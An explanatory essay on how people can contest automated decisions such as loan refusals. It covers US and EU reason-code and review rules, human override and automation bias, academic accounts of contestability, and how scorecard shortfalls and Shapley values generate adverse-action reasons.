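# Contesting automated decisions: reason codes, human override and the quality of review

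## How an automated decision is made, explained and reviewed

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or that a person makes largely by following software output. Banks, insurers, employers and public agencies use these decisions to grant or refuse loans, close accounts, approve medical treatment and select people for investigation. The software need not be artificial intelligence. California, Colorado and Connecticut have requirements for automated decisions that begin in 2027, and these can also cover plain rules, thresholds and scoring rubrics, according to a legal overview that Mondaq published in July 2026. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system. The affected person is the person the decision concerns, and an adverse decision is one that refuses, ends or worsens something for that person.

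Affected people have two main safeguards against a wrong adverse decision. First, the deployer gives them reasons, often as reason codes, which are short standard statements that software picks from a fixed list. Second, a human reviewer can check the case and override the software's output, replacing it with a different decision. The usual argument for these safeguards is that they give people a real chance to challenge an automated decision, because someone who knows the reasons can point out the mistake and the reviewer can correct it.

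That argument holds only if several conditions are met. The reason codes must name the factors that determined the decision, and the affected person must be able to act on them. People must also appeal. The reviewer must have enough time to examine the case, must actually examine it, and must improve on the software's decision often enough to matter. Someone must also be able to reconstruct what the software did, perhaps months later.

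### Where the two safeguards come from

The duty to give reasons developed in American consumer credit. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) traces the background to the 1960s, when banks began to use mainframe computers and shared data to calculate the risk that a borrower would default. Congress responded with the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which gave consumers access to their credit reports. Lenders' current duty to state why they refused credit comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a mid-1970s law against discrimination in lending. Regulation B, which implements that Act, changed in July 2026. The three major changes described in *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), by the law firm Husch Blackwell, concern discrimination claims, the discouragement of applicants and special lending programmes, and do not alter the duty to give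 reasons.

*The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (Djeffal, 2020) traces the right to human intervention in automated decisions to a French scandal over SAFARI, a government plan to link its data on every citizen through a single identifier. The French parliament responded in 1978 with a law that prohibited fully automated decisions by public bodies and private firms, after a parliamentary report had warned of a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer". A 1995 directive extended a weaker version of the rule across the European Union, where it was little enforced, according to the Future of Privacy Forum (2022). Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) later replaced it. Where the GDPR permits software alone to make a significant decision, the affected person can generally demand human intervention, give their own view and contest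 the outcome.

### One loan refusal, from application to appeal

A hypothetical applicant asks a US lender for a $10,000 personal loan. The applicant opened a first credit account only two years ago, missed a payment eleven months ago but has since caught up, and has applied for credit four times in the past six months. The applicant owes $1,800 on a credit card with a $6,000 limit, but the card company has reported the limit as $2,000.

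The lender first collects data from the application form and from a credit report supplied by a consumer reporting agency, a company that gathers records on borrowers. According to *Introduction to Credit Scoring* by FICO, the company behind a widely used American credit score, most lenders report each account's type, opening date, limit or loan amount, balance and payment history. The report also lists inquiries, which are lenders' requests for the report in the past two years. The lender's software uses the balance and the limit to calculate utilisation, the share of the available credit that the borrower is using. In this example, the balance is 1,800 and the true limit is 6,000, so utilisation is 30%. The report wrongly gives the limit as 2,000, so the software calculates 90%. Nothing else in the file contradicts the wrong limit, so neither the software nor a person can detect the error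 from the file alone.

A scoring model then turns each item into points and adds them up. The total, or score, estimates how likely the applicant is to repay, based on the repayment histories of many earlier customers. If the applicant scores 188 and the lender's threshold, the lowest score it will accept, is 200, the system outputs a refusal. The threshold is a business choice, separate from the model. If the lender had set it at 185, the same data and model would have led to a loan.

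At this lender, an underwriter, an employee who assesses loan applications, must approve each refusal before it takes effect. The underwriter sees the score and the recommendation, can consult the credit report, and clicks to confirm. That click is a sign-off, a recorded approval by a named person who takes responsibility for the decision. The decision can still be automated despite the sign-off. Landau and colleagues give the example of a loan officer who must refuse anyone without a score above 580 and so refuses an applicant with exactly 580. In their view, the algorithm has effectively made that decision. Other lenders give the person a larger role. *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on Regulation B from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, describes systems in which a score in a "gray band" does not decide the outcome and a person then judges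 the application.

The lender's software also has to produce reasons, and in this case it selects four. Their numbers and slightly shortened wording come from the code list in FICO (2013).

| Code | Statement | What lies behind it | Is the data right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Length of time accounts have been established | First account two years old | Yes |
| 10 | Proportion of balances to credit limits on revolving accounts is too high | Utilisation of 90% | No, it is 30% |
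| 13 | Time since delinquency is too recent or unknown | Missed payment eleven months ago | Yes |
| 08 | Too many inquiries last 12 months | Four applications for credit | Yes |

A reason code shows where an applicant lost points, which doesn't necessarily mean they did something wrong. myFICO's *What Are Credit Score Reason Codes?* explains that even people with very high scores get codes, because they fall just short of the maximum on something. One missed payment can also trigger several codes.

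The applicant receives an adverse action notice, the letter that US law requires after a credit refusal. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the lender must send it within 30 days of receiving the completed application. The letter must either state the specific principal reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant how to request them within 60 days. The reasons must be factors that the system actually scored, and it is not enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. According to the commentary, there is no fixed number of reasons, but giving more than four is unlikely to help. If the lender also used a credit score from a reporting agency, the letter must include that score and its key factors, but listing those factors does not satisfy the duty to give reasons for the refusal.

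These rules still allow the lender to explain very little. The lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without saying whether the residence was too short. Our applicant learns that card balances are too high in proportion to limits, but not that the software used 90%, or a limit of $2,000. The applicant may well start paying off the card. To discover the error, the applicant has to order the credit report and notice that the limit is wrong.

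The sample notices in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* direct applicants to the credit reporting agency, where they can request a free copy of their report within 60 days and dispute inaccurate entries. The notices also state that the agency "played no part in our decision". The lender made the decision, using data that the agency keeps and can correct. A successful dispute therefore corrects the applicant's record for the next application but does not by itself reopen this one, because Regulation B's notice rule requires the lender to give reasons but does not require it to reconsider.

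European law goes further. Directive 2023/2225 on consumer credit (Council of the European Union) covers creditworthiness assessments that involve automated processing of personal data. The consumer can obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, express a point of view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. The lender must tell a refused applicant about the automated processing, the right to human assessment and the procedure for contesting the decision. These rules have applied since 20 November 2026, as The Legal 500's *Consumer Credit Directive II (CCD2)* (2026) reports, so there has been little time to see how lenders carry them out. Under the directive, consumers must still use a separate complaint procedure to challenge what a credit database contains.

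Suppose that our American lender voluntarily runs an appeals desk, and the applicant sends in a card statement showing the $6,000 limit. A reviewer can leave the refusal in place, override it, or rerun the application with the correct limit. Rerunning it depends on a version record, which documents the model, rules, thresholds and data that produced the decision. Without one, the reviewer may be using a newer model, and a score of 204 from that model would not show that the old one would have passed the applicant. Landau and colleagues therefore want a contestable system to be able to reproduce a past decision, with the same inputs giving the same outputs at the time of the challenge. The applicant cannot tell from the letter whether the correct limit would add the missing 12 points, because that depends on how the model scores utilisation.

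A wrong limit is among the easiest errors to contest, because a single document proves it. Landau and colleagues list harder ones. The developers may have trained the system on biased or irrelevant data, or the software may encode the law or policy incorrectly. A human may misread an unclear recommendation. A system that relies on probabilities will also be wrong about some people even when nobody has made a mistake. Some applicants who score 188, for example, would have repaid in full. Our applicant may be one of them, but no card statement could show it, and all four reason codes would still be true.

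### Review before the decision takes effect and review after a challenge

The underwriter and the appeal reviewer in this story have quite different jobs, though both are the "human in the loop" and people discussing human oversight often conflate them.

An underwriter who signs off refusals before they take effect has to find the bad ones among cases that mostly look ordinary, with no complaints to guide the search. An appeal reviewer starts with a single case and a person's claim that something specific is wrong with it, which greatly narrows the search. But appeals cover only the people who file them, while review before a refusal takes effect can cover every refused applicant, including those who would never write a letter.

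The underwriter and the appeal reviewer also have different information. The underwriter has roughly what the software had, plus the software's conclusion. This doesn't help our applicant, because the report and the score agree and are both wrong about the limit. The conclusion may even do harm. Djeffal quotes the European Commission, in its explanation of the draft that became the 1995 directive, on the "apparently objective and incontrovertible character" of a machine's result, to which a human may give too much weight. Researchers now call this tendency automation bias. The appeal reviewer also sees the earlier result and is exposed to the same bias, but has the card statement as well. An appeal mainly adds new evidence from outside the system.

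Incentives are harder to pin down, and vary with the employer. An underwriter who approves a loan that goes bad can be identified, but a good customer who is wrongly turned away borrows elsewhere and the bank never finds out. Underwriters usually also have a queue of applications, and confirming the system's output is the quickest way through it. The European consumer credit directive addresses part of this by providing that the pay of staff who assess creditworthiness must not depend on the number or proportion of applications accepted. That wording would not cover a bonus for files completed per hour. For the appeal reviewer, an override amounts to telling colleagues, or the supplier of an expensive system, that they got it wrong. However, an applicant who has already complained once may go on to a regulator or a court, so a careless refusal at this stage carries some risk for the bank.

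Some rules set the same minimum requirements for human involvement before a decision and in an appeal. In both cases, according to Mondaq, California's regulations require the person to review the output, know how to use it and have authority to change the decision.

### The same parts in other systems

Banks must also watch for money laundering, and they use an automated compliance system for the first check. This is software that checks transactions or customers against rules and flags, blocks or refuses them. A typical rule looks for a run of cash deposits just under the amount that the bank has to report to the authorities. When a customer's deposits match the rule, the software raises an alert with a code for that rule, which goes to an analyst inside the bank rather than to the customer. The analyst clears some alerts and escalates others to colleagues, who can report the customer or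 propose closing the account. Much of the human review therefore happens before the customer notices anything. A customer who later complains about a closed account is in a worse position than our loan applicant, because many countries forbid a bank to reveal that it has reported someone as suspicious. The person who handles the complaint may know the reason but be unable to share it, so the customer has to contest the decision without being told what they are suspected of.

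Health insurers use a similar arrangement for prior authorisation, the approval a doctor must get before the insurer will pay for certain treatments. The doctor submits a diagnosis and records, which software can compare with the insurer's coverage criteria, so the threshold is a checklist rather than a number. A request that meets the criteria may be approved automatically. One that does not may go to a nurse or physician working for the insurer. If that reviewer signs off on a refusal, the patient gets a letter with a reason such as "not medically necessary". On appeal, the doctor can send further records and argue the case to another clinician. What that clinician will consider matters, because the checklist may differ from the legal standard. Landau and colleagues, writing about government programmes, argue that where the legal test is medical necessity, nobody should presume that the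 software's factors are the only way to show it. A patient with a right to contest the decision must be able to present relevant facts that were not among those factors. A reviewer who checks only whether the software applied its list correctly would miss them.

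## What it means to be able to contest a decision

The loan applicant with the wrong card limit could pay down the card and apply again in a few months, or send the lender a card statement and demand that it reconsider the refusal. The applicant could also ask whether the lender should be using this scoring model for anyone. Each response needs different information, though people tend to call all of them "challenging the algorithm".

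Contestation is an affected person's demand that the deployer review, correct or revoke a past decision. Recourse is a way for the person to get a better decision next time by changing their own situation. Justification concerns whether the deployer should use the system at all.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes contestation from recourse. It defines a decision as contestable if the affected person has information that can serve as a basis for demanding its revocation, which includes a review, a correction or a rerun. Contestation aims to change a decision that the deployer has already made, while recourse concerns the next one. Both can draw on information about the past or the future. Someone planning a new application may need to work out why the last one failed, and someone contesting an old refusal may cite an upcoming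 policy change.

Recourse is also cooperative, while contestation is adversarial. A job applicant who hears that one more internship would have led to an interview, and goes looking for one, has accepted that the rejection was sound and that the advice reflects how the model works. Someone who contests a decision believes that something went wrong, and the deployer may prefer that they never find out what, since an exposed error can lose the deployer trust or money. The same reason code can therefore help with recourse and hinder contestation. "Proportion of balances to credit limits is too high" sounds like advice to pay off the card, and an applicant who follows it has accepted the false figure of 90%. Some facts are useful only for contestation. Applicants can't act on the information that they would have got the job if they were younger, but it may be exactly what they need to contest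 the rejection.

Justification requires the deployer and developers to show that the model is reliable and fair for everyone it will be used to judge, whereas contestation requires the affected person to find the error. Huang and Grote compare justification to public trust in science, where experts check the work and everyone else is entitled to know that they did.

### What makes a decision wrong

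Contesting a decision presumes that it may be wrong, which can mean at least two things. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes them by comparing the deployer's decision with two ideal decisions.

Suppose a lender wants to lend only to people who will repay. The *normatively correct* decision is to grant the loan exactly when the applicant would repay. ("Normative" refers to the lender's aim, which may not be a good one.) The lender can't know in advance who will repay, so it works with probabilities. Let p(x) be the true probability that a person with characteristics x repays, and t the probability above which the lender will lend. The *epistemically correct* decision is to grant the loan when p(x) > t. But the lender doesn't know p(x) either. It has a model q that estimates p and a file z that records x, possibly with mistakes, so it actually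 grants the loan when q(z) > t.

Suppose the lender sets t at 0.90. Given the correct card limit, our applicant's true probability of repaying is 0.94, but the wrong limit lowers the model's estimate to 0.86. The refusal is epistemically incorrect, because the applicant would have passed the lender's own threshold if the lender had known the correct limit. A second applicant has an accurate file, and the true probability and the estimate are both 0.86, so that refusal is epistemically correct. But of every 100 applicants like this one, 86 would have repaid, and for each of them the refusal was normatively incorrect.

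Freiesleben and his co-authors describe three kinds of evidence that should, by a deployer's own standards, lead it to reverse a decision. The deployer may have used incorrect values, as with the card limit. It may have left out a fact about the person that would outweigh the rest. Or several equally well-supported models may disagree about the person, so that the refusal depends on which one the lender happened to pick. An applicant could document a wrong value or a missing fact on their own, but showing that the models disagree requires access to the alternative models.

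### How much evidence a challenge needs

Huang and Grote distinguish two standards of evidence. Under a *triggering standard*, the person must show a serious possibility of error to start a review. Under an *overturn standard*, the person's evidence must be enough to reverse the decision. Their definition of contestability uses the triggering standard.

The card statement easily meets the triggering standard. It doesn't meet the overturn standard, because nobody knows whether the correct limit adds the missing 12 points until the lender reruns the application. Often the affected person has a fact that casts doubt on the decision, but only the deployer can run the model to check whether the decision would change. If a deployer reviews only cases that already meet the overturn standard, it demands proof that it alone can produce.

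Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, treats this gap as the main problem. An applicant who learns that their risk score was 0.73 has an explanation of sorts but can't check the score or test what would have changed it. Stewart lists five points at which a challenge can fail. The person may get no reason, or a reason without the evidence to test it. They may have evidence but nowhere to take it, or find an appeal process with no criteria for success. They may also win and see no correction. Stewart argues that most law and research deals only with the missing reason.

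Stewart also collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. Challengers with at least partial access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 resolved cases, counting settlements of $50,000 or more as successes. Those without access succeeded in 1 of 11. Stewart warns that selection effects almost certainly shape this contrast. In borderline cases, Stewart also recorded partial access if the challengers could state a specific, testable claim about the system, so a good case could itself count as access. The figures are therefore weak evidence that giving people access would make them win. Evidence can also be useless where the law doesn't recognise the claim. Challengers had full access in all six cases against online platforms, but lost every one because Section 230, a US statute, shields platforms from liability.

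### Contestation as an ongoing relation

Others define contestability much more broadly. In *Contestable AI by Design*, Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022) reviewed research published between 2016 and 2021 and concluded that a contestable system is open to human intervention throughout its life, from the first design discussions onward. Their account centers on a "procedural relationship" in which affected people and the humans who control the system can answer each other's arguments. A lender that reads an applicant's letter and replies "refusal upheld" has provided human intervention, but on this view there has been no contestation, because nobody responded to what the applicant said.

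Their proposals cover much more than individual appeals. Before a system exists, affected groups would argue with developers about which data and categories it should use. A second automated system, run by someone outside the deployer, could check each decision and send disagreements to a human. Deployers could publish appeal cases so that people can compare their treatment with others'. Reviewers would need the authority to change decisions and more information than the system gave them.

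Huang and Grote discuss this broader definition but prefer their own, because the information that justifies a system for a whole population can differ from what one person needs to dispute one decision. Their definition is certainly easier to apply, since one can check whether a particular letter gave an applicant a basis for demanding review. But they assume for simplicity that the decision is fully automated, which excludes cases where a human decides with the software's advice, including the underwriter who signs off refusals. Having the right information also does not oblige anyone to respond to it, and Huang and Grote acknowledge that a meaningful challenge depends on background conditions such as legal protections too. The account by Alfrink and his co-authors is more useful for judging whether a human review is worth anything.

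Lawyers start from what the person can require of the deployer. Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue in *The Right to Contest AI* that the United States should give individuals a right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process. Due process is the principle that the state must give people notice and a hearing before taking something important from them. The new right would supplement rules that govern systems as a whole. Kaminski and Urban sort possible versions of it along two axes. One runs from rules, whose content the law fixes in advance, to standards, which someone interprets afterwards. The other runs from procedure to substance, meaning what the person is entitled to get. The examples in this table are hypothetical.

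| | Mostly procedure | Mostly substance |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | A second employee must answer every challenge within 30 days | The lender must reverse a refusal if a corrected figure takes the score past the threshold |
| Standard | The lender must reconsider the case fairly | The decision must be reasonable in light of all the facts |

The choice matters to our applicant because, under a purely procedural rule, the lender could comply by having a second employee confirm the refusal on day 29. The GDPR's right to contest is closer to a standard, because Article 22 does not specify what the deployer must do in response.

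### Grounds of challenge

A person contesting a decision has to say what is wrong with it. Most complaints fit one of five grounds.

| Ground | Example | What the person has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | A credit report gives a $6,000 card limit as $2,000 | The right figure |
| Misapplied rule | An insurer requires six weeks of physiotherapy, but its software counts only sessions that this insurer paid for | What the rule says and how the software applied it |
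| Forbidden factor | A hiring filter rejects people because of their age | That the outcome depended on the factor |
| A pattern that does not fit this person | A bank's model flags frequent cash deposits, and the customer runs a market stall | Why the usual pattern fails here |
| A bad rule | A lender sets its threshold so high that it refuses most people who would repay | Why the deployer should change the rule for everyone |

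Reason codes help less with the grounds further down the table. A reason code can point to a data item that is wrong, but if a rule was misapplied, the patient would also need to see the calculation. A forbidden factor is unlikely to appear in a list of reasons, and it can be a valid ground even if it wasn't the main reason for the decision. Huang and Grote argue that a person has sufficient grounds to contest a decision if they would have been accepted had they been of a different race, with everything else the same.

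A single rejected applicant can rarely show that hiring software discriminates. Stewart describes a case that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, brought against the tutoring company iTutorGroup. By examining outcomes across many applicants, the agency could show that the company's software filtered out those over 55, while each applicant would have seen only their own rejection. The case settled for $365,000.

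To argue that a pattern doesn't fit them, a person has to know what the pattern is and why they are an exception. The stallholder can probably do that, but a patient may need a doctor's knowledge to see that there is anything to dispute in a medical prediction.

### Three hard cases

An applicant may contest a loan refusal even if the file is accurate, the model is sound and the applicant would have defaulted. The challenge should fail, but the decision is still contestable. This is a good reason to prefer the triggering standard, since nobody knows at the outset which challenges have merit. Freiesleben et al. call a decision "contestable" only if it is incorrect, which excludes this refusal. Their definition works in theory but gives an appeals desk no way to decide which cases to open. Lending poses an additional difficulty. Evidence may settle whether a student cheated, but nobody will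 ever observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid, because the lender never made the loan.

Some people never learn that a decision was made about them. An employer's software might rank an applicant 400th, and no recruiter opens the application. The applicant assumes that the field was strong. Stewart's list leaves out this situation, because its first item, not knowing why a decision came out as it did, applies only to someone who knows there was a decision. Landau and colleagues call notice an "essential prerequisite" of contestability. They want agencies to notify the public before they adopt an automated system, and to notify each affected person that software decided the case or helped to. Without notice to the individual, only an outsider who can see many outcomes, as the agency could in the iTutorGroup case, is likely to discover the problem.

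The third case is a person who objects to the rule itself. Someone who scores 188 might say that a threshold of 200 is too cautious, or a student might say that using AI in an exam shouldn't count as cheating. Freiesleben and his co-authors set such objections aside, and Huang and Grote treat them as a matter of justification. This makes practical sense, because a reviewer who lowers the threshold for one complainant treats everyone else with the same score unfairly. But if an individual appeal is the wrong place for the objection, people need another way to raise it. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* calls for the law to recognise forms of a group right to contest AI systems, and *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that the results of individual challenges should feed back into the rules. The boundary between objecting to a decision and objecting to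 a rule isn't sharp. A bank can treat one stallholder's complaint that the cash-deposit pattern doesn't fit as an exception, but 300 such complaints probably mean that the rule is bad.

### The argument in seven premises

The usual argument for reason codes and human review, that together they open an automated decision to real challenge, rests on seven premises.

1. The stated reasons are the real ones. They accurately reflect what the model did in this case, a property that researchers call faithfulness.
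2. The affected person can use them to identify an error or support a claim.
3. A reviewer has the power to change the outcome.
4. Reviewers use that power well, so that their changes improve on the system's decisions.
5. They still do so under load, with a full queue and limited time.
6. The deployer can reconstruct the decision from its version records.
7. People do appeal, and when they are right the deployer corrects the error.

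Not every challenge needs all seven premises. An applicant who happens to check their credit report can find a wrong limit even if the reason codes are nonsense. Someone who suspects a forbidden factor has no such document to check, so they depend heavily on the first two premises or on outside help. Premises 3 to 5 also apply to an underwriter who checks refusals before they take effect, without an appeal. Most of the premises are matters of degree; for example, reviewers may catch plain data errors reliably and miss nearly everything else.

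### Is individual explanation worth its cost?

Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) grounds such a right in what she calls informed self-advocacy, a person's ability to understand decisions about them and act in their own interest. Some philosophers oppose this view and think the effort to explain decisions is misdirected. On Taylor's framing, which follows Vredenburgh's, people have a right to explanations only if the explanations are valuable enough to justify the burden of providing them.

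Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, gives three reasons to doubt that people should have a right to an explanation of automated decisions. First, it may be impossible to say reliably which factors made the difference in a complex model. Second, even a true explanation may not be the one the person needs. If a lender cites a short loan history, the applicant may want to know whether that matters as a sign of responsible borrowing or only because it goes along with being wealthy, but a model has no motives that could settle this. Third, full explanations would require far more openness than anyone demanded of bank managers. Taylor would instead judge automated systems by their outcomes. On this view, if a system consistently favours the rich, that is reason enough to act, however the system reached its decisions.

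In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that in most cases such a right is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or a poor way to secure what people want from it. They grant that an explanation is sometimes the only thing that would catch an unjustified decision, but consider these cases "too rare and scattered" to support a right. Thomas Grote, who co-wrote the account of contestability above, made a related argument in an earlier paper with Paulo (2025). According to Huang and Grote, that paper argues that laypeople lack the statistical and specialist knowledge to interpret explanations of algorithms, and favours an approach closer to that of medicine, where independent institutions establish that a product is safe and patients don't have to examine it themselves.

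These arguments are strong against complex models and ambitious explanations, but weaker against a points-based credit score, since Taylor accepts that simple systems may pose no such barrier. US lenders have also had to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s, although Taylor means much fuller explanations than four short codes.

Advance testing can't identify the people whose cases a model will get wrong. A model that is right 95% of the time will still get 50,000 of a million decisions wrong. Testing also wouldn't reveal that a card company had misreported one customer's limit. Explanation didn't reveal that error either, so the applicant had to look at the data to find it. Huang and Grote themselves say that the best way to find such errors is to have people confirm their records. So one could accept much of the case against explanation and still think that people should be able to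 see their data and demand a review.

The main reply to the sceptics concerns agency. Huang and Grote object that if we rely only on outcome assessments or safety institutions, individuals lose any part in decisions about their own lives. An applicant who is wrongly refused could only hope that an auditor eventually notices a pattern. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) adds procedural arguments to those about outcomes, and concludes that we should avoid systems that largely replace human decision-making and leave people to check the outputs. Taylor concedes that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would protect individual autonomy.

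The reply based on agency is persuasive, but it doesn't establish how much explanation is worth its cost. Huang and Grote call their own remedy, which would let people query the model several times with a caseworker's help, a "modest attempt", and they leave open how much cost is tolerable. Testing and individual challenges catch different errors, so deployers have good reason to use both, as Kaminski and Urban recommend.

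Agency also requires that a challenge can change the decision. Edwards and Veale (2018) warn in *Enslaving the Algorithm* of a "transparency fallacy", in which information about an algorithm gives people only the illusion of a remedy. They add that individual rights in privacy law have long placed an unreasonable burden on ordinary people. If an applicant spends three evenings assembling documents that the reviewer never opens, the applicant has gained no control over the decision and would have been better off with a well-tested model and no appeals process.

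## How reason codes are produced and whether they state the real reasons

A challenge to a refused loan usually starts from the reasons in the adverse action notice. The first premise of the usual argument is that these reasons are faithful to what the model did. A reason can be faithful even when the data are wrong. The code for high card balances in our applicant's letter was faithful because the model deducted points for a utilisation of 90%, although the true figure was 30%. It would have been unfaithful if utilisation had barely affected the score.

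A lender can misstate its reasons for refusing credit without meaning to mislead anyone. Its software has to work out which factors mattered most, and for all but the simplest models there are several reasonable ways to do that. These methods can produce different reasons for the same refusal.

### The legal duty and its current state

The commentary on Regulation B requires the lender to give only reasons that the system scored, and forbids it to leave out any factor that was a principal reason. According to the CFPB, the lender must disclose such a factor even if the applicant may not see how it relates to repayment, as with the age of a car.

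When a person also judges the application, the reasons must come from the stage the application failed. If our applicant had passed the scoring and the underwriter had then refused the loan, the letter would have to give the underwriter's reasons. If the score had fallen in a gray band and the underwriter had refused after reviewing the application, the letter would have to give reasons from both stages. A lender that automatically refuses everyone who has declared bankruptcy must give the bankruptcy as a reason.

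Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan note in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) that lenders keep to four reasons in practice, although Regulation B doesn't require this. The Fair Credit Reporting Act does limit the separate list of key factors behind a credit score to four, or five if the number of inquiries is one of them.

Neither the statute nor the regulation clearly defines a principal reason, so the choice of reasons has to depend on the purpose of the notice. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, find two purposes in the law's history. The notice is meant to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain their refusals, and to show applicants where they fell short so that they can improve their record or correct an error.

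The CFPB has withdrawn its guidance on how the duty applies to AI, but the duty remains because the statute, the notice rule and the commentary are still in place. A 2022 circular had stated that lenders must give accurate reasons for decisions by complex algorithms, as for any other decision. The CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that a lender could rely on the checklist of reasons in the sample notices only if the reasons it ticked were specific and were the principal ones. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents.

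The CFPB's 2026 amendments, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), revise sections 1002.4, 1002.6, 1002.8 and 1002.15 and some of the commentary, but not the notice rule, section 1002.9. The National Consumer Law Center opposes the amendments, and its *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) describes a lawsuit to strike them down. The notice duty should stay as it is even if the lawsuit succeeds.

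The amendments may still make the notices more important in discrimination cases. The amendments removed the "effects test", under which a neutral policy could count as discrimination because of its unequal results. The new text covers intentional discrimination, including neutral criteria that a lender adopts as stand-ins for a protected characteristic. An applicant who brings such a claim needs evidence of why the lender refused them. The notice is the lender's own statement of its reasons, but it is poor evidence if those are not the real reasons.

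### Points lost on a scorecard

A scorecard like our lender's adds up points for each factor. To find the reasons for a refusal, the software compares the applicant's points on each factor with a reference value, ranks the shortfalls and reports the largest ones.

The commentary describes two acceptable references: the average among applicants whose total was at or slightly above the passing score, and the average among all applicants. A lender may also use any method that produces results substantially similar to those of either. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022), by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, reports that a common practice is to compare applicants with the maximum or near-maximum on each factor.

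The table gives an invented breakdown of our applicant's score, with the shortfall on each factor in brackets.

| Factor | Applicant | Average just above the threshold | Average of all applicants | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 20 | 29 (9) | 31 (11) | 60 (40) |
| Utilisation, recorded as 90% | 18 | 25 (7) | 19 (1) | 40 (22) |
| Time since missed payment | 25 | 30 (5) | 32 (7) | 45 (20) |
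| Recent inquiries | 30 | 34 (4) | 33 (3) | 40 (10) |
| Income | 40 | 41 (1) | 45 (5) | 70 (30) |
| Time in current job | 55 | 44 (−11) | 46 (−9) | 60 (5) |
| Total | 188 | 203 | 206 | 315 |

Compared with applicants just above the threshold, our applicant has the four largest shortfalls in history, utilisation, the missed payment and inquiries, which are the reasons in the letter. If the comparison is with all applicants, income replaces utilisation. Many people who want a personal loan already have high card balances, so 18 points for utilisation is close to average. If the comparison is with the maximum points, the reasons are history, income, utilisation and the missed payment.

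The applicant, model, score and refusal are the same in each case, and every letter is true in that the applicant scored below the reference on each factor it names. But a letter that compares the applicant with all applicants gives the applicant no reason to check the card limit, and the commentary expressly permits that comparison.

Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the threshold. The letter is supposed to explain why the lender refused rather than approved the application, and to show the applicant where they fell short. This seems right to us for a scorecard. The maximum is a poor reference because it favours factors with a wide range of points. In this example, it makes income the second reason for refusal, although the applicant's income earns almost as many points as that of people who narrowly qualify.

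Barocas and colleagues point out that neither of the commentary's reference points is the threshold itself. Comparing an applicant with an average identifies the applicant's greatest weaknesses, which may not be the easiest to fix. They add that it is unclear whether lenders use the commentary's methods.

Nair and colleagues consider using the point on the approval boundary nearest to the applicant as the reference. That would show the smallest changes that lead to a loan, but the lender only estimates where the boundary lies. The reference would also differ between applicants, which might be hard to explain to customers who compare letters.

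### Shapley values

In many machine learning models, the effect of one factor depends on the others, so the software has no column of points to read. It needs a feature attribution, a method that assigns each input a share of the credit or blame for the score. Nair and colleagues use the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains of a cooperative game among its players. For a refused loan, the method works as follows:

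1. The lender picks a reference profile, such as an applicant it would approve.
2. The software starts from that profile and switches the factors one at a time to the refused applicant's values, recording how much the score changes at each switch.
3. It does this for every possible order of switching and averages the changes for each factor.

The averages add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score. Three factors have six possible orders and eight combinations of values to run through the model. Each added factor doubles the number of combinations, so 20 factors need about a million.

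For an additive score, none of this averaging is necessary. Suppose that the score is

s(x) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

where x holds the applicant's values and each w is a fixed weight. Let b be the reference profile. When the software switches factor j from b_j to x_j, all the other terms keep the values they had before the switch, so they cancel when it subtracts the old score from the new one. The change is

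w_j x_j − w_j b_j = w_j(x_j − b_j)

This is the same in every order, so the average over all orders, which is the Shapley value, is also w_j(x_j − b_j). Apart from the sign, it is also the shortfall in points on a scorecard. The two methods therefore give the same reasons whenever the score is additive and the lender uses the same reference for both. Real scorecards often award points in bands, such as one number for utilisation under 30% and another for 30% to 50%. The same cancellation works with the points for each band in place of w_j x_j.

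So replacing shortfalls with Shapley values on an ordinary scorecard changes nothing, and the lender still has to choose a reference. It may also have to choose a scale. Nair and colleagues prefer to divide up the log-odds of default, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of repayment, because lenders typically fit their models on that scale. A model that is additive in log-odds is not additive in probability, so an applicant's Shapley values could rank differently on the two scales.

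### When factors interact

Shanklin and colleagues work through an example with the same four factors as our applicant's letter. A short credit history and high utilisation together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. A missed payment adds 3 and inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the file. The applicant has all four problems and the reference profile has none, so the difference in log-odds to explain is 9.5.

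The software switches history before utilisation in half of the possible orders and after it in the other half. Whichever of the two it switches first adds 0 and the other adds 4, so each gets an average of 2. The Shapley values are therefore 3 for the missed payment, 2.5 for inquiries, and 2 each for history and utilisation. If the lender gives two reasons, it names the missed payment and the inquiries.

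The letter omits the misreported utilisation, although correcting it would help the applicant more than changing either factor the letter names. Suppose a utilisation of 30% does not count as high and the lender refuses anyone whose log-odds exceed the reference by more than 6. Correcting utilisation alone lowers the difference from 9.5 to 5.5, so the applicant gets the loan. Removing only the missed payment would leave 6.5, and removing only the inquiries would leave 7, so neither would be enough.

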